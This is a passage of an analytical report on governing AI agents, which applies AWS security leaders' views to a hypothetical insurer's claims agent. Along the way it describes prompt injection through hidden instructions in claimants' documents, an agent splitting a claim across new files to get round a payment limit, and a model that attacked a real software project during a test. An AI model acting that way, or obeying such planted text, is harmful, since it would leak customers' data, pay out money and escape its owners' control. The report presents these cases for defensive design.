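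A risk committee is probably the best choice for the insurer. A security committee like Amazon's might focus on leaks of medical data and miss unfair refusals, while a technology committee might be too keen on the project. The full board should still decide how far to automate decisions about customers.

Quarterly meetings may be too infrequent. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that management report monthly, or even every two weeks, and warn against letting the people being overseen set the terms of oversight. Drexel LeBow's *Directors Dialogue Digest* (2026) describes boards moving from quarterly reviews towards continuous engagement, especially on AI. AWS's quarterly board review only partly meets this need, but the weekly meeting means that management doesn't have to wait three months.

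Rodgers's advice on risk ownership leaves out what the law expects of directors. The American law firm Fenwick says in *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) that directors' fiduciary duties, their legal duties to act in the company's interests, include setting up and monitoring AI governance, particularly where AI is critical to the business. In *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence*, Geltzer, Lewis and colleagues (2026) expect courts to hear more cases about AI risk and report that only a minority of boards have formal governance frameworks. For companies active in the EU, the Institute of Directors points to the AI Act's training requirements and to new rules from December 2026 on compensation for defective AI products. The insurer's directors keep their own duties even with the head of claims as risk owner, so they need a record showing that they asked about the tool and followed up on the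 answers.

### Would this suit a smaller company?

AWS's leaders admit some of their arrangements depend on size. Selipsky said AWS has thousands of people working only on security, which wouldn't make economic sense for most companies. Schmidt estimated that keeping one engineer on call takes about seven people, and Amazon can spread that cost over many businesses, each with its own CISO. Amazon has also elected Kevin Mandia, a founder of cybersecurity companies, to its board. A firm with 60 employees, one IT manager and five directors can't copy any of this.

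Garman nevertheless recommends a weekly security meeting to the chief executives of AWS's customers. If eight people meet for an hour a week, 50 weeks a year, they spend 400 hours, or about a fifth of one full-time job. That is little time for AWS but a lot for a small firm, which would have nothing to discuss in many weeks. A small firm could instead have three people meet for half an hour a month, which takes 18 hours a year, provided the IT manager can call the chief executive at once about anything urgent.

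Selipsky's advice on priorities suits small firms better. In the AWS interview *Security-First Leadership*, he told Rodgers that a farm equipment maker and a large social media site should not invest in the same protections, and that each should first work out where security matters most to its business. The Institute of Directors likewise says that good AI governance depends on a company's sector, size and maturity.

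A small firm will probably buy finished applications, so its provider will do most of the technical security work. The firm still needs to read the contract, decide what data staff may enter, and name somebody with the authority to end the use of a tool. It can also find its AI applications more easily than Amazon, which had to build a system to do so. The head of a 60-person firm can ask everyone in a morning what they use, and will get honest answers if staff don't expect to be punished for them.

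## AI agents and the controls used for human and system accounts

The insurer's letter-writing tool only produces text, which a claims handler reads before sending. An AI agent acts directly in other software, for example by changing records, sending messages or moving money, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone sees them. In September 2025 Dave Vellante of theCUBE asked Rodgers how managing agents differs from managing people, and what that means for security.

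Rodgers thought the controls should stay much the same. He called an agent "really no different" from a human account or a system account (a login used by software) "once you define the lanes in which it operates". Companies have for years limited each system account to the access its task requires. This rule, called least privilege, also applies to people and would still apply to agents. So would entitlement reviews, in which a company regularly checks who or what has access to which systems and whether they still need it. Regulated companies already have to review their staff's access. Rodgers thought they should also be reviewing system accounts, and agents would be added to those reviews.

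Rodgers expected agents to begin with very specific jobs and narrow permissions. The company would monitor them and grant more access as they proved to behave as expected. If a review found that an agent had also done three things nobody foresaw, the company would revisit its governance rules. Rodgers called this discipline, and his argument depends on companies reading the logs, which is harder than granting permissions.

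### From reading files to paying claims

Rodgers didn't specify how much evidence should justify giving an agent more access, or who should grant it, so a company would have to decide both. For example, the hypothetical insurer might introduce a claims agent in three steps.

| Step | What the agent can do | Evidence needed first | Who approves the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open the files of claims assigned to it and summarise them for handlers | Tests on copies of old files, some with hidden instructions; a working log that the agent can't edit | Head of claims, once the CISO has confirmed the access limits |
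| Drafting | Prepare payments, which a handler approves or rejects one by one | Three months of logs showing no attempt to open other files; few enough errors in the summaries | Head of claims, with the CISO's written opinion |
| Paying | Pay up to $200 per claim and $5,000 a day without asking | 3,000 drafts of $200 or less with no serious error, including in a sample that a second handler rechecked | Head of claims and finance director, within a limit set by the board's risk committee |

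The head of claims appears in every row because she owns the risk. The evidence column follows AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, in which Mark Ryland, a director in AWS's Office of the CISO, and two colleagues advise companies to record what an agent recommended, what a person decided and what then happened. If the record is good for long enough, the company can replace approval in advance with a check afterwards, but only for that type of operation, so a good record on windscreen claims would not entitle the agent to settle injury claims.

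After 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the insurer can be fairly confident that the agent's true error rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a record. At 40 payments a day for 250 days, the agent would make 10,000 payments a year. Up to ten might be wrong, at a total cost of no more than $2,000, which the head of claims could reasonably accept. After only 300 clean drafts, the insurer could be equally confident only that the error rate was below 1%, which could mean up to 100 wrong payments a year and a cost of up to $20,000.

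This calculation assumes that future claims will resemble those in the trial, but fraudsters will try to submit different ones. If one of them finds an invoice wording that always gets the agent to pay, 1,000 false claims overnight could cost $200,000. The daily limit would cut the loss to $5,000 if the payment system enforces it. If the limit were only a written instruction to the agent, an attacker could try to override it with other text. AWS therefore wants companies to put fixed controls outside the agent that govern which tools, operations and data it can reach. AWS sells a product for this, AgentCore, but companies can apply the principle without it.

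The drafting step also has a weakness, because a handler who has approved 500 correct drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Ryland and his colleagues warn that too many approval requests make approval a reflex and shift the blame to people "placed in a position to fail". They would reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences, initially including financial transactions.

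Handlers also need to know enough to challenge the agent's drafts. Rodgers told theCUBE that AWS could perhaps automate much of the work of its most junior security analysts, but wants them to learn how to fix problems manually. Many of its systems therefore suggest checks for the analysts to do themselves. If an insurer stopped training new handlers because the agent drafted everything, it would eventually have nobody able to check the drafts.

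### What the account comparison leaves out

A traditional system account runs a program that follows the same rules each time, while an agent interprets its instructions, so its results can vary. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Gee Rittenhouse, the company's vice president for agentic security, writes that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response once and one that breaks company policy the next time, and concludes that one-time assessments are no longer enough.

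Hidden instructions in a claimant's documents could mislead the claims agent, just as they could mislead the letter-writing tool. People can be tricked too, so in this respect an agent is more like a human account than a system account. But Ryland and his colleagues point out that a person may stop or ask a manager when something looks odd, while an agent may not notice the ambiguity or know about an unwritten rule. It can also repeat its mistake hundreds of times before anyone intervenes.

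The hardest problem for Rodgers's argument is that an agent can combine permitted actions in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose the insurer also lets its agent open new claim files. If instructed to settle small claims quickly, the agent might handle a $900 claim by opening five files and paying $180 on each. Every action is within its permissions, and the total is well below the daily limit. An entitlement review that checks permissions one at a time would not detect the problem.

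Rittenhouse warns in particular against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The claims agent would have all three if it could read medical notes, open claimants' documents and send emails. A hidden instruction in one claimant's document could then lead it to email another claimant's medical history to a stranger. He recommends designs in which no component has all three. The insurer could have one component extract only dates and amounts from uploaded documents, and another send standard letters without seeing the uploads.

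Amy Herzog, who succeeded Chris Betz as AWS's CISO, said in TechRadar's *Threat actors have a goal in mind and they'll use whatever path* that agents designed to mimic people had not been the most successful. Her team got better results from agents that each did one job well and worked together within a larger system. Narrow jobs make least privilege easier to apply, although somebody still has to check what the agents can do together.

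Changes to the agent also complicate staged permissions. A new version of the underlying model can alter the agent's behaviour without changing its permissions, which a quarterly access review would miss. The 3,000 clean drafts are evidence about the old version, so the insurer should test the new one and perhaps go back to approving each payment for a while. AWS recommends testing after model updates and being ready to bring back human oversight.

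When Vellante asked whether a human would always be in the loop, Rodgers said it was too early to know. He compared the uncertainty to the early days of cloud computing, when customers asked where their data was and whether they could secure it. He agreed that agents take matters "one step further" but insisted that they still have to operate within the basic building blocks of security.

An agent differs greatly from a rented server because it chooses many of its own actions, while the server runs whatever program the customer puts on it. Rodgers's remedy of reviewing what happened and changing the rules works well when the company can undo the damage, as with a bad summary, but badly when an agent has already sent a medical record to a stranger. The company needs to block such actions or require a person's approval beforehand, however reliable the agent has been.

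Least privilege still applies to AI agents and becomes more important, because it limits the damage from behaviour nobody predicted. Entitlement reviews remain useful only if companies extend them to cover combinations of permissions and repeat them whenever the agent changes. Comparing agents with accounts therefore helps companies decide what an agent should be able to access, but is little help in predicting how it will use that access.

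### Agents that suppliers switch on

An entitlement review can cover only the agents a company knows about. In AWS's *AI Agents*, Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, told Rodgers that another CISO worried about how a customer would know if a supplier had suddenly turned on AI agents in its systems. Rodgers replied that this was a very old problem, "who is doing what when", except that the actor was no longer human.

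That is the right question, but the insurer may not be able to answer it from the usual records. Suppose a claims software supplier's staff have for years used an account at the insurer to correct faulty records. The supplier then gives the job to an agent that uses the same login. The account's permissions haven't changed, and the log still shows the supplier's name, the action and the time, so the insurer has no sign that software is now choosing which records to correct.

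The insurer could require suppliers to give notice before they introduce an agent, and to use a separate account for it. Rittenhouse likewise wants every agent to have its own identity, with temporary credentials and a traceable record of who authorised each action. Separate accounts would make Rodgers's comparison more useful, since a company can review an agent's account only if the agent has one. But a small customer may have little power to make a large software supplier accept these terms.

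Britton replied that agents also bring new challenges, because people are no longer involved once agents deal directly with each other. He had already questioned whether connected agents would respect access limits or let data spill between systems. If the supplier's agent requests a file from the insurer's agent, the insurer has to know whom the supplier's agent is acting for and whether that person could have opened the file directly.

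### Amy Herzog and the "rethink of identity"

Rodgers returned to the subject with Herzog in the AWS podcast episode *Beyond Human Identity* (March 2026). AWS's summary of the episode lists "why agentic AI demands a rethink of identity" among its topics. The phrase is weak evidence that Herzog disagrees with Rodgers's view that an agent is no different from an existing account, because it comes from AWS's publicity and isn't a quotation from Herzog.

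Her public remarks elsewhere are similar to his. In Constellation Research's *AWS re:Inforce 2025*, she says of generative AI that "the playbook is the same as always". At AWS's re:Invent conference later that year, she told TechRadar that the basic security needs remained and the challenge was extending them to agents. She thought it sometimes helped to realize that "this isn't too different to what we had yesterday".

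AWS's marketing is inconsistent about whether AI agents need new security controls. AWS titled one of Herzog's conference sessions "The Old Security Playbook Is Dead", but promised in the description to show how the company runs "proven fundamentals at machine speed". A post on AWS's partner blog about the identity-security company SailPoint calls agents "a fundamentally new type of identity", but recommends treating them with the same rigour as human identities, including regular access reviews. SailPoint and AWS both sell products for these identities.

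These positions can be reconciled, because a company can keep the principle of least privilege and still have to rebuild the system that applies it. A staff account may belong to one person for years, whereas an agent might need access to a single claim for four minutes, on behalf of a particular handler. Rodgers is right about the principle, but the phrase "no different" could lead an executive to underestimate the work and the budget.

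### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Rodgers cites ISO 42001 (in full, ISO/IEC 42001) as a sign of AWS's discipline. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to direct its AI work. A certificate means an outside auditor has examined the system within a stated scope and found that it meets those requirements.

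A certificate for the insurer would give directors evidence that it had a process for deciding when the claims agent could start making payments. But they would not know whether 3,000 drafts were enough, or whether a cleverly worded invoice could fool the agent. They would learn even less from AWS's certificate, because the insurer, not AWS, chooses the agent's permissions. A director could usefully ask whether the insurer's certificate covers the agent and what its last review found.

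Rodgers told theCUBE that AWS was "the first to achieve" the certification and that the other providers had since followed. He was evidently comparing AWS only with other cloud providers. Even so, the claim is a company's boast about itself, and being first has no bearing on whether a customer's agent is under control.

### Evidence from late 2026

The best recent support for Rodgers's defence of the basics comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, but that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. Established security practice was not obsolete, though organisations that neglected it had less room for error. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers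 across sectors automating more of their work.

These findings concern criminals' agents attacking from outside. They support Rodgers's point that the basics of security still matter, but don't test whether a company can manage its own agents with the controls it uses for accounts. The agency has since sharpened its tone. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Old defences may still work, but companies will have less time to apply them. Britton had made a similar point to Rodgers, that a defender working at human speed would lose to attackers working at machine speed.

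The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance bears more directly on least privilege. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps were familiar, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Entitlement reviews are meant to catch such permissions. The attack is a reason to review AI tools' access as well, since an attacker who takes over a tool may gain whatever access it has. Segal's account doesn't establish that tighter limits on the tool would have prevented the theft.

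An October 2026 account from the UK AI Security Institute describes a model that attacked a real software project during a test. The incident is relevant to Rodgers's condition that somebody must first define the agent's lanes. A model can attack a real project only if it can reach one, so a company needs to limit an agent's access as strictly in testing as in live use. The insurer should test its claims agent on copied files, with no connection to the payment system or outside email.
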